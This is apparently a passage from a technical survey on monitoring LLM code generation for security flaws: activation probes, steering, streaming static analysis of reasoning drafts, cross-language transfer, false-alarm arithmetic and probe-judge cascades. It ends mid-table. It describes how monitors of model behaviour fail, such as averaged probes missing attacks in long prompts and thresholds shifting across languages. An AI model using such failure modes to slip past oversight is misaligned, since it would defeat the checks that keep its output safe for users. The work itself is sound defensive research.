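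*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* tests probes on 4,260 pairs of Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair contains a safe and a vulnerable response to the same prompt, so a probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any code is generated, would score 50%. Linear probes on the model's activations, averaged over the whole response, reached 71 to 87% accuracy in the best layer, depending on the weakness type.

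CodeQL supplied the labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with CodeQL. The methods section gives the 80/20 ratio of the training-validation split but not how pairs were assigned. Ten programs from one prompt can form up to 25 pairs, and if these were divided between the two sets, the accuracy would be too high. The probe's input is averaged over every token of the response, so the probe can only run after the model has finished, and the result doesn't show how early in the program the signal appears.

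Wendlinger and colleagues look at individual tokens, using the security direction v from their steering experiments. To get the activations for it, they show the model a secure and an insecure snippet, marked (A) and (B), append one of the letters as the answer, and record the activation at that letter. About 50 pairs are enough for the direction to stabilise. While the model writes code, each token's activation h then gets the score

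cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖).

A low or negative score suggests insecure code. The paper's example has two versions of a function that hashes passwords, one of which uses MD5, an outdated and unsafe algorithm. The three highest scores are all in the secure version, and the three lowest in the MD5 version.

Wendlinger and colleagues base their claim that models are often aware of vulnerabilities on this kind of comparison, but one example can't show how often they are. It also doesn't show whether the information was available before the model chose the token, because the activation at a token already includes that token. A low score at `md5` could mean only that the model associates the name with insecure code once it appears. A drop in the score at the token just before `md5` would be better evidence that the information was available when the model chose it.

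The paper reports no AUROC, recall or false positive rate for the token scores. The closest result is for a classifier that sorts insecure snippets into four weakness types, with an F1 of up to 0.72 in layer 14. This tests whether the model distinguishes kinds of vulnerable code, not whether it distinguishes vulnerable code from secure code. The result also conflicts with the main text, which places the separation between weakness types around layers 20 to 25, where the F1 is only 0.44 to 0.48.

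In the steering experiments, adding v to the activations raised the share of programs that were both working and secure on CWEval by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points across four models. Subtracting v on another benchmark, CodeGuard+, lowered that share for four of six models.

The attention heads that most affect whether a model prefers safe code aren necessarily the best ones for detecting insecure code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao switched off individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and measured how the model's preference for the safe program changed. The size of this effect was almost unrelated to how well a probe on the same head could distinguish safe code from insecure code.

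Wendlinger and colleagues suggest a real-time detector that raises an alert when the score drops below a threshold, but leave it to future work. The threshold would have to be strict because the detector would test every token. If errors were independent, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token would flag 26% of secure 300-token programs.

No published study seems to have scored a token-by-token probe against a security oracle. Such a study would need several programs per prompt, each with test results. Researchers could then compute the probe's AUROC after every token, comparing only programs from the same prompt, and see how soon it rises above 0.5.

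### Scanning each completed statement

A static analyzer can also check code as the model writes it, as in the line-by-line Semgrep guidance described earlier. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning models, which often draft the program in a long chain of thought before answering. In tests of six open-weight models on 173 tasks from the CWEval and SecCodeBench benchmarks, between 52 and 99.8% of the lines in the final code had already appeared word for word in a draft. After completing the draft that best matched the final code, the models reasoned for another 203 to 6,028 tokens on average, which leaves time to catch a flaw before the code is delivered.

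In one example, Qwen3.6-35B had to write code that builds a web address from a user-supplied prefix and a trusted domain. Early in its reasoning, the model listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid. Its draft checked only for slashes and empty strings, and the model delivered that draft unchanged. The prefix `evil.com#` passes this check and sends the request to evil.com, because everything after `#` is not part of the host name.

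SecReason re-parses the draft as tokens arrive. After each complete statement, it applies the rules that need only that statement, such as one that flags calls to `hashlib.md5()`. Rules that follow data across several statements run when a function containing a potentially dangerous call is complete, when the code block ends, and when the model finishes generating. If a rule matches, SecReason pauses the model, inserts a warning with a suggested fix into its reasoning, and lets it continue.

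Han and colleagues first replayed the recorded output without interrupting it. Of the 888 programs that worked, 324 failed a security test. SecReason flagged 323 of these, including 299 while the model was still reasoning. The median first alert came when 54 to 82% of the output remained, depending on the model.

These numbers depend on rules that a language model wrote from programs for the same 173 tasks. When Han and colleagues derived the rules from a random half of the tasks, recall was 97.0% on that half and 7.0% on the other. The near-perfect result therefore shows that scanning during generation works when suitable rules already exist, but not that SecReason can find flaws in new tasks.

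Semgrep's official rules give a more realistic estimate, with 36.7% recall and 59.8% precision on the 888 finished programs. These figures imply that the rules flagged about 14% of the secure programs.

Scanning incomplete code doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In a separate test with the official rules, Han and colleagues found that SecReason and an ordinary whole-file scan had similar F1 scores on complete programs. On fragments, SecReason's recall was 12.5 to 15.2 points higher because it can analyse the valid parts of a file that doesn't parse. The vulnerable samples came from CyberSecEval, whose labels rely on an analyzer, so the comparison between the two scans is more reliable than either scan's recall.

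An early scan can also flag a vulnerability that the model later fixes. SecReason raised alerts during the reasoning for 70 of the 564 programs that ended up secure. Han and colleagues checked these alerts by hand and found that 45 of the drafts were vulnerable and that the model had later fixed them without help. The other 25 alerts were false. A monitor that blocked the model at the first alert would have stopped all 70 programs.

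The model can reject SecReason's warnings. To test whether it does, Han and colleagues weakened the rules until they matched harmless code on 15 tasks. In a sample of the interrupted runs, the model rejected the false warning 45% of the time. The share of programs that didn't work rose by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 11 points when the same warnings came after the program was finished, with a request to repair it.

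They tested whether real warnings lead to safer code on two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using only tasks on which the model had written insecure code at least once in five attempts. Here are the shares of programs that worked and were secure:

| Model and benchmark | No warnings | Warnings after the program | Warnings during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CWEval | 14.4% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
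| Qwen, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma, CWEval | 4.5% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the warning itself. Giving it earlier adds only 2 to 6 points, a difference that was significant for Qwen (p = 0.047) but not for Gemma (p = 0.078). Earlier warnings more clearly save tokens, since repairing finished programs took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many.

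The table uses the rules written for these tasks. With Semgrep's official rules, warnings during reasoning raised the share across both benchmarks from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. Most of the programs that stayed insecure never triggered a warning.

A security reminder in the prompt helped less than the task-specific warnings. Han and colleagues read the reasoning behind 187 insecure programs that the models wrote despite such a reminder. In 72% of them, the model had identified the possible vulnerability but either treated the fix as outside its task or fixed it incompletely. This supports the idea that models write flaws they have recognised more directly than one example of token scores does. However, the analysis covers only two models, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

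### What each method can use as the code appears

The methods differ in when information becomes available to them. If a model writes `find_user` from the first section, they have the following to work with:

| Moment | Prompt-end probe | Probe on the generator at each token | Statement scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt ends | The request and the model's activations | The same | No code yet |
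| The line that reads `username` is complete | Nothing new | The code so far | A source of untrusted data, but no flaw |
| The model is about to write the first `+` | Nothing new | Possibly a sign of the coming concatenation | An unfinished statement, which the scan skips |
| The query line is complete | Nothing new | The concatenation | A match for a rule like Bandit's B608 |
| The function is complete | Nothing new | The whole function | The full path from `request.args` to `execute` |

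A token-by-token probe could have its biggest advantage in the third row, because it might give a warning before the flaw exists. The missing experiment would have to show whether the activations contain a usable signal at that point.

The flaw in the tar function is harder to find by scanning statements because it is a missing check. A probe doesn't need rules for every valid form of that check, although it could still fail to detect an unusual one.

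Lbath and Amini call their reviewer probe real-time because it takes about one second per function, which is fast enough to check each function before an agent moves on to the next. But it gives no warning while the model is still writing the function.

Running time is unlikely to determine which method to use. SecReason's scans took 0.9% of the generation time on average and 3.2% for the fastest model, and a linear probe adds only a weighted sum per token. Access to the model is the bigger obstacle. Probes on the generator need its activations, while SecReason needs the full reasoning text and a way to interrupt the model. Han and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because those models' interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning.

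## Transfer to other languages and weakness types

A team that trains a probe on its Python web services may later want to use it on another project, on a type of flaw missing from the training data, or on a C program. A detector can work in one of these cases and fail in another. A new project changes names, helper functions and style, while a new weakness type changes what the flaw looks like. A new language changes most of the tokens and often which flaws are possible, since ordinary Python code can't overflow a buffer.

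| Study | New project | New weakness type | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | Yes, in Python | Yes, in Python | Preliminary runs on C/C++ only |
| Melo and colleagues | No grouping by project mentioned | Yes, in C | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No grouping by project mentioned | No, one probe per type | No |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | No, variants of the same prompts | No, one probe per type | No, one probe per language |
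| Wendlinger and colleagues | Not tested for detection | Not tested for detection | For steering only |

Sternfeld and colleagues cover five languages, the most of any study here, but they train a new probe for each, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on one language works on another.

### New weakness types

Melo and colleagues sorted their C pairs into four families: memory safety, injection, resource management and information disclosure. They computed a vulnerability direction from the training pairs of one family and used it to rank held-out pairs from the other families. The direction from memory-safety flaws ranked 83.9% of the information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of the resource-leak pairs correctly. Accuracy was lower for injection, at 70 to 75%.

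The paper also gives a mean of 83.9% over all the families, which is hard to reconcile with the individual values. Four families make 12 combinations. If three of them involve injection and reach at most 75%, and the others reach at most the reported maximum of 87%, the plain average can't be higher than about 83% and is probably nearer 81%. The mean may be weighted by the number of pairs, or the figure for one combination may have been copied by mistake. Either way, transfer is well above the 50% expected by chance.

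All these values come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and are averaged over every layer. That includes the last layer, where the direction works much less well even when the family stays the same. The averaging may therefore explain part of the gap between these values and the 87 to 88% on familiar types.

Injection pairs don't seem inherently harder to rank, because they ranked about as well as the others when the training data included injection flaws. The weaker transfer may come from how the flaws are fixed. Repairs for memory errors and leaks tend to add code, such as a bounds check or a call that frees memory. The usual repair for SQL injection rewrites an expression, as in `find_user`, which keeps the same number of lines. If the direction partly tracks the checks that fixes add, it should transfer well between memory errors and leaks and less well to injection.

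The fairest measure of how much worse Wiryadi's probes do on new weakness types compares the 169 PatchEval vulnerabilities whose type appears in the training data with all 234 whose type doesn't. The win-rates of 61 to 67% given earlier cover only the vulnerabilities of unseen types that have a single changed function, and there is no matching figure for seen types.

| Reviewer model | Types seen in training | Unseen types | Difference |
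|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 9.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 10.4 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 2.9 points |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | −0.4 points |

With samples of this size, each difference has a margin of error of about nine points. The drop for the two Qwen models is just large enough to distinguish from chance, while the results for the other three are consistent with a similar drop or none. Picking up the weakness type also didn't weaken the general signal, since the probe on Qwen 14B has the best win-rate in both columns.

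Some of the unseen types may be similar to those in the training data. Wiryadi counts a vulnerability as unseen if none of its CWE labels matches one of the four training types. By that rule, a flaw labelled only CWE-77, the general category for command injection, would be unseen even though the training data include CWE-78, which covers operating-system command injection. The two sets may also differ in how many of their fixes change several functions.

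Both studies measure transfer by ranking pairs, and neither reports an AUROC or a false positive rate on single functions with an unseen weakness type.

### New languages

Wiryadi's preliminary runs scored at chance on the weakness types found mainly in C and C++. These runs tested transfer only if the probe was trained on Python rather than C, and the paper doesn't specify which.

C alone is unlikely to explain the chance-level scores. Linear methods trained on C code ranked most C pairs correctly in two studies, one by Melo and colleagues and one by Cichoń and Dmitruk, although length may account for part of that result.

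Wendlinger and colleagues offer indirect evidence about transfer. They computed a security direction for each of Python, C++ and Java, and compared the directions at layer 15 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, they computed a functional correctness direction the same way from working and buggy Python programs.

| Model | Python and C++ | Python and Java | C++ and Java | Python security and correctness |
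|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The security directions are much closer to one another than to the correctness direction, so the shared question format doesn't explain their similarity. Changing the language affects the security direction little more than changing the dataset does. For Llama 3.1, directions from three Python datasets had similarities of 0.58 to 0.75, about the same as between languages. For StarCoder2, the similarities between Python datasets were 0.92 to 0.95, slightly higher than between languages.

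However, the examples for all three languages come from one synthetic collection, and the directions may reflect patterns specific to it. If its secure versions tend to contain more checking code in every language, the directions will look alike for that reason. In the Java examples, the secure and insecure versions differ in length by 159 characters on average, and Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that the longer Java samples contain unrelated content.

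The worked model from the discussion of pairs gives a rough idea of what such a similarity is worth. If a borrowed direction has a cosine similarity of ρ with the target language's own direction, it picks up only ρδ of the shift δ that a vulnerability causes. With unchanged noise,

win-rate = Φ(ρδ / (σ√2)).

If the win-rate is 87.5% in the original language, a similarity of 0.85 would give a win-rate of 84% in another language, and a similarity of 0.58 would give 75%. These figures are only illustrative, because the similarities and the 87.5% were not measured on the same data.

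A yes-or-no detector also needs a threshold, which can fail to transfer even when the direction does. In the same model, a threshold that flags 10% of secure Python functions lies 24 points above their average score. If Java functions scored 20 points higher than Python functions for reasons unrelated to security, the same threshold would flag 42% of secure Java functions. The ranking within Java would not change, so a team could fix much of the problem by setting a new threshold on a sample of its own Java code.

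Wendlinger and colleagues applied a direction from one language to others, but for steering. They derived it from Python snippets alone and added it to models' activations while the models wrote programs for CWEval in all five of its languages. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points, but these figures pool the five languages, and about a fifth of the tasks are in Python. If only the Python programs had improved, the largest gain would have required an improvement of about 16 points on them, which seems unlikely, but the smallest would have required only about 5. Results broken down by language would show whether the other languages improved. Even if they did, this would show that the direction influences what a model writes in C or Go, not that it detects insecure code there.

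### Rules for each language

Static analyzers don't learn from examples, so somebody has to provide a parser and rules for each language. The rules apply to any project whose libraries they cover, but they rarely catch a flaw for which nobody wrote a rule. For example, the recall of SecReason's rules collapsed on new tasks.

Coverage also varies between analyzers for the same language. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, each based on a CWE that affects these languages. The models are now old and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2. Each answered the prompts twice, once as a general assistant and once with a system prompt about writing secure code. The researchers checked the resulting 1,600 or so files with three analyzers: CodeQL, the commercial tool Snyk Code, and CodeShield, a set of regular expressions and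 Semgrep rules from Meta for filtering generated code.

CodeQL reported 38 weakness types, Snyk Code 13 and CodeShield 3. According to the paper, the three tools have no type in common, and CodeQL and Snyk Code share only three types. The real overlap is four, because the paper's tables list path traversal as CWE-023 for CodeQL and CWE-23 for Snyk Code, and it was apparently treated as two types.

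Other differences between the tools also come partly from how they label weaknesses. All three report memory errors, but Snyk Code mostly uses the label for heap overflows (CWE-122), CodeShield mostly uses a broad label for buffer errors (CWE-119), and CodeQL mostly uses the labels for unchecked copies and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-120 and CWE-787). Four of CodeQL's path-related types have identical counts in all 20 sets of programs, which suggests that each alert carried four labels, inflating CodeQL's total. An evaluation that credits an analyzer only for naming the right CWE should therefore group related labels first.

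CodeQL flagged 51 of the 161 files written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Snyk Code flagged none, a difference that labels can't explain. Shahid and colleagues have no tests or human labels, so their data don't show which tool was more accurate.

Many of CodeQL's alerts concern a habit specific to C. The most common label, with 422 occurrences across all the programs, is for ignoring a function's return value, as in this example:

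```c
int count;
scanf("%d", &count);
```

If the user types a word instead of a number, `scanf` leaves `count` uninitialised and reports the failure through its return value, which this code ignores. Python's `int(input())` would stop with an error. The C version is a mistake, but whether an attacker could exploit it depends on what the program does with `count`. A higher alert rate for C than for Python may therefore reflect the languages and their rule sets more than the danger of the programs.

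In this study, CodeQL could also analyse only files that compiled. Some generated files had syntax errors or needed missing libraries, and Gemini, Llama 2 and CodeLlama produced the most such files. Shahid and colleagues divide the number of flagged files by the number of all generated files, so a file that CodeQL never analysed counts as free of alerts. Their rates, 5 to 35% depending on the model and system prompt, therefore understate the share of analysable files that CodeQL flagged. Llama 2 with the security prompt had the lowest rate, but it also produced no code for 22 of the 84 prompts, mostly because it refused.

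CASTLE's C programs and Firouzi and Ghafari's mixed corpus differ in tasks, weaknesses and labelling methods as well as language, so comparing CodeQL's recall on the two doesn't isolate the effect of language.

An LLM judge needs no new rules or training data for another language, but it may still be more accurate in some languages than in others. The 32B model that Yu and colleagues prompted did well on SQL injection and badly on C functions. But SVEN's SQL injection examples are in Python, so both the language and the weakness type differed, and either could explain the gap.

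### An experiment to separate the effects

To measure the effect of language alone, researchers would need the same tasks in several languages, with the same security tests for each version. CWEval comes close to this, since any two of its five languages share at least seven weakness types. The comparison would have to exclude memory errors, since they can't occur in every language.

Several models would write several programs per task in each language, and the tests would label the ones that work. The researchers would then train a probe on four languages and test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each language held out in turn. The test tasks must also be new, or a probe could remember that a certain task usually goes wrong and apply this to the version in another language. Holding out some weakness types as well gives four conditions:

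| | Weakness type in the training data | New weakness type |
|---|---|---|
| **Language in the training data** | Baseline: only the tasks are new | Effect of the weakness type |
| **New language** | Effect of the language | Both effects together |

Researchers should train every probe on the same number of programs, which would remove the sample-size question that Wiryadi had to leave open. They should compare scores between secure and insecure programs for the same task in the same language, and report the false positive rate twice, once with the threshold from the training languages and once with a threshold reset for the new language.

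Testing the probe on a new language also helps show what it has learned. A text classifier that counts identifiers and symbols should lose most of its advantage when `request.args` becomes `req.query`, so a probe that still works is probably not relying on particular words. It could still be relying on length, because a missing check makes a program shorter in any language. Running the analyzers, with each language's own rules, and an LLM judge on the same programs would give per-language recall for all three kinds of detector on matched tasks.

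The main obstacle to testing transfer is that there are too few tasks. Detecting a drop in win-rate from 75% to 65% with 80% probability takes about 330 independent pairs in each language. Programs for the same task aren't independent, so even hundreds of samples from CWEval's tasks would not be enough. Someone would have to write many more tasks, with tests in every language.

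## False alarms at realistic rates of insecure code

In most of the tests on generated code described so far, more than a third of the programs were insecure. Newer models write insecure code less often. Rahman and colleagues gave 80 security-sensitive tasks to Claude Opus 5, and only 6% of its working programs failed a security test. When insecure code is this rare, a detector with even a modest false positive rate raises more false alarms than correct ones.

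### From the base rate to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all the programs checked, a share b·r are insecure and flagged, and a share (1 − b)·f are secure and flagged. So

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

Among 1,000 programs of which 500 are insecure, a hypothetical detector with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 250 insecure programs and 50 secure ones, for a precision of 83%. If only 60 were insecure, the same detector would flag 30 insecure programs and 94 secure ones, and its precision would drop to 24%.

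In terms of odds, the formula is

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × r / f.

Suppose a detector flags a fraction r of insecure programs and a fraction f of secure ones. When 6% of programs are insecure, there are about 16 secure programs for every insecure one, so r/f must be about 16 for half the alerts to be correct.

F1 also depends on the base rate. Flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the functions are vulnerable, but only 0.11 when 6% are.

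### False positive rates behind the published results

Two of the studies that compare analyzers with independent labels publish recall and precision, but not the false positive rate. Solving the formula for f recovers it:

f = b·r·(1 − precision) / ((1 − b)·precision).

For CodeQL on the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled, the false positive rate is 0.39 × 0.34 × 0.33 / (0.61 × 0.67), or about 11%. The false positive rates and the last column in the table come from similar calculations and don't appear in the papers. The last three rows cover the working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote in the study by Lunghi and colleagues, who counted a program as flagged if either Bandit or Semgrep raised an alert.

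| Detector and programs | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Published precision | Precision at a 6% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, GPT-4o corpus | 39% | 54% | 32% | 52% | 10% |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o corpus | 39% | 34% | 11% | 67% | 17% |
| Both agree, GPT-4o corpus | 39% | 30% | 6% | 76% | 24% |
| Bandit or Semgrep, SecEvalPlus | 62% | 4% | 2% | 75% | 11% |
| Bandit or Semgrep, BaxBench | 41% | 32% | 36% | 39% | 5.5% |
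| Bandit or Semgrep, RiskyPy | 46% | 94% | 86% | 48% | 6.5% |

At the lower base rate, about nine in ten Semgrep alerts and five in six CodeQL alerts would be false. On BaxBench and RiskyPy, a flagged program would be about as likely to be insecure as one picked at random. The SecEvalPlus row looks better but is based on only three false alarms.

CodeQL's false positive rate is consistent with the paper's statement that the tool flagged 20% of the programs. The paper's figure for how often CodeQL agreed with the reviewers would imply a false positive rate nearer 22%, but that figure conflicts with the tool's recall and precision.

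A clean result is also weak evidence that a program is secure. If 6% of programs are insecure, about 4% of those that Semgrep passes are still insecure, as are between 4 and 5% of those that CodeQL passes.

Detectors that looked precise earlier would also be less precise where vulnerable code is rarer. Xiong and Zhang's best filter for analyzer alerts would have a precision of 93% on their Java test suite, where about half the programs are vulnerable. If only 6% were vulnerable, its precision would be 44% with the same recall and false positive rate.

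### Do recall and the false positive rate carry over?

The last column assumes that a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same when a better model writes the code, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A stronger model probably stops writing easily recognised flaws, such as concatenated SQL, before it stops omitting authorization checks. Analyzers would then catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws. Secure code from a stronger model might also trigger fewer alerts, because the model avoids `eval` and similar calls.

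Lunghi and colleagues ran the same analyzers on three models' solutions to the same tasks, which allows a partial check. On RiskyPy, the derived false positive rate is 70% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 71% for Qwen2.5-72B and 86% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three. But the rate varies far more between benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it ranges from 2% on SecEvalPlus to 86% on RiskyPy. A team that wants to know its own false positive rate should therefore measure it on the kind of code it works with, even if that code comes from a different model.

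The 6% rate is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues call their results for frontier models directional, because 80 tasks are few and a model that fails a task once tends to fail it every time. If each task counts as one observation, the 95% interval is roughly 3 to 14%, and CodeQL's precision would be between 9 and 34%. All the tasks involve a known weakness, so the rate for everyday code could be lower. If it were 1%, precision would be about 2% for Semgrep and 3% for CodeQL. But about a third of the working programs from two agents built on small Qwen models were insecure, and for a team using agents like those, a much smaller share of alarms would be false.

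Rahman and colleagues also report the only figures here that directly compare analyzers with LLM judges, since they ran several methods on the same programs and set each to a false positive rate of 12%. At a 6% base rate, the recalls they report imply a precision of 9% for the static analyzers, 10% for the GPT-5.6 Sol judge, 13% for the yes/no probability and 15% for audit pressure. With any of these methods, at least five out of six alerts would be false.

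### Probes on the same scale

Studies of probes usually report AUROC, which doesn't fix a recall or a false positive rate. Converting it takes another assumption. Suppose that the scores of secure and vulnerable functions both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and r = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

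The best single-function AUROC from Melo and colleagues, 0.648, corresponds to d = 0.54. If its threshold were set to flag 11% of secure functions, the same share CodeQL flags on the GPT-4o corpus, that probe would detect about 24% of vulnerable ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Wiryadi's best probe on held-out SVEN functions (AUROC 0.846) would detect about 58%, and the weakest (0.77) about 42%. If 6% of functions were vulnerable, precision would be 13% for Melo and colleagues' probe and 26% for Wiryadi's best.

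These numbers can't be used to rank the probes against CodeQL, which had a recall of 34%, because the probe results come from C and Python functions that people wrote and CodeQL's come from programs that GPT-4o wrote. Nobody knows how either probe would do on GPT-4o's programs.

The recall estimate also depends on the assumption that vulnerable and secure scores are equally spread. At an AUROC of 0.648, equal spread gives a recall of 24%. Recall rises to 36% if vulnerable scores vary 1.5 times as widely as secure ones, and falls to 12% if secure scores vary 1.5 times as widely as vulnerable ones.

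*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured recall that can be used to test the conversion, though on a different problem. Its probes look for conversations in which a chatbot's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B has a mean AUROC of 0.916 over six test sets. The formula converts this to a recall of 35% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the paper's best probe reached 43%. The conversion therefore gives the right order of magnitude but can be off by several percentage points.

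A detector with a recall of 43% at a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 73% even if only 6% of the code were vulnerable. For rare flaws, performance at very low false positive rates matters more than the AUROC, so studies of probes on vulnerable code should report that performance.

### Calibration

A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so about 80% of the programs that score near 0.80 are insecure. Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector that gives every program a score of 0.06 is perfectly calibrated if 6% of them are insecure, but it doesn't rank insecure programs above secure ones. Doubling a calibrated probe's logit (the value inside the sigmoid) for every program makes the probe overconfident but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

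Calibration lets a team calculate its review threshold from costs alone, which it can't do with uncalibrated scores. If missing a flaw costs c times as much as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the threshold is 10%.

A probe fitted to vulnerable functions and their fixes has seen data in which half the code is vulnerable, so its scores are too high for code in which 6% is. If the probe was calibrated on the training mix, the correction is simple:

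corrected odds = p / (1 − p) × b / (1 − b).

In the first section's invented example, the probe gave `find_user` a score of 0.90 and the repaired version 0.70. Corrected for a base rate of 6%, these scores become 0.36 and 0.13. The version with the concatenated query still ranks higher, but both are more likely safe than vulnerable. A program would need an uncorrected score of 0.94 to reach a corrected probability of 50%.

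This correction adjusts for a change in the share of code that is flawed. It does not help when a new language or task shifts all the scores, as in the earlier examples, because the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Kramár and colleagues measured how badly a fixed threshold can fail, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than vulnerable code. They chose each threshold on short prompts and then applied it to long ones, most of them over 900,000 tokens because they included whole code repositories.

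| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes short attacks, so almost none reach the threshold. Taking the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely, because any one of a million harmless tokens can push the score over the threshold. The error rates don't show how many of these errors a new threshold could prevent. A probe trained on single functions is likely to have similar problems when applied to whole files.

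McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their probes and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. The size of the error varied by dataset, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. Prompted and fine-tuned language models were also poorly calibrated, which suggests that an LLM judge's yes/no probabilities need a calibration check too.

No study that trains probes on vulnerable code seems to report a calibrated threshold on unseen code. Wiryadi's accuracies at a threshold of 0.5 come closest. They are for projects the probe had not seen, but with the same weakness types and a roughly even mix of vulnerable and fixed functions.

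A team can control the number of alerts on new code without any labels. If it flags only the highest-scoring 10% of recent programs, and 6% of all programs are insecure, the false positive rate can't exceed 0.10/0.94, or 10.6%. Estimating recall, however, requires labelled insecure programs. At this base rate, a random sample of 1,000 programs contains about 60 insecure ones, which leaves a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. Labels can also improve the detector. McKenzie and colleagues found that further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved their probes, but they used a balanced set of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. A balanced set of 32 programs would need 16 insecure ones, and finding those at a 6% base rate means labelling a few hundred programs.

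### Requiring two detectors to agree

If two detectors made independent errors, requiring both to raise an alert would multiply their recalls and their false positive rates. Since false positive rates are usually lower than recalls, precision would rise. For Semgrep and CodeQL on the GPT-4o corpus, independence would give a recall of 18% and a false positive rate of 3%, but the actual figures are 30% and 6%. The tools find many of the same flaws and share more than half of CodeQL's false alarms, probably because both have rules for the same patterns.

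A team that already runs CodeQL would still benefit from requiring Semgrep to agree. At a base rate of 6%, ignoring the alerts that Semgrep doesn't confirm would lower recall by four percentage points and raise precision from 17% to 24%. Accepting an alert from either tool would raise recall to 58%, but it would lower precision to 9%, with a false positive rate of 37%.

Detectors that work differently should share fewer mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* (2024), a study of probes that detect harmful model outputs, reports that the probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. If that held for code, flagging a program only when both CodeQL and the probe with an AUROC of 0.846 flag it would give a recall of 20% and, at a 6% base rate, a precision of about 52%. No study has tested this calculation's assumption that probes and analyzers make independent errors on generated programs,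 and both could easily overlook the same missing check.

The only combination measured on generated code gained less. When Rahman and colleagues combined audit pressure with static analyzers, recall at a 12% false positive rate rose from 32% to 37%. If 6% of the code were insecure, precision would rise from 15% to 16%.

### A cheap probe before an expensive judge

Running a strong LLM judge on every program is costly, so a team may want a probe to decide which programs the judge reads. This arrangement is called a cascade. Its cost per program is

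cost of the probe + k × cost of the judge,

where k is the share of programs passed on.

Kramár and colleagues measured the two-threshold cascade described in the first section. Their error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By this measure, their selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

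McKenzie and colleagues found smaller savings, typically two to three times. Their cascade matched a fine-tuned 8B model while using that model on only 40% of the conversations. They averaged the probe's and the language model's scores wherever both were available. This usually helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, though adding a prompted 1B model made the results much worse. A second model can correct mistakes like one in their examples, where the probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. The rating changed when they removed the word "emergency".

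McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge the conversations with scores closest to the median. That makes sense for test sets that are half high-stakes, but it would not suit rare flaws. If 6% of programs are insecure, the median-scoring program is almost certainly secure. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.846, only programs with scores in about the top 1% are more likely to be insecure than secure. The judge should therefore read the highest-scoring programs. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for real use.

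A cascade might screen 1,000 programs, 60 of them insecure, with a probe and then an LLM judge. The probe has an AUROC of 0.846 and a lenient threshold that flags 40% of secure code. It sends 376 secure programs and 53 insecure ones to the judge. This example assumes that the judge has the 21% recall and 12% false positive rate that Rahman and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its errors are independent of the probe's.

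| | Judge alone | Probe, then judge |
|---|---|---|
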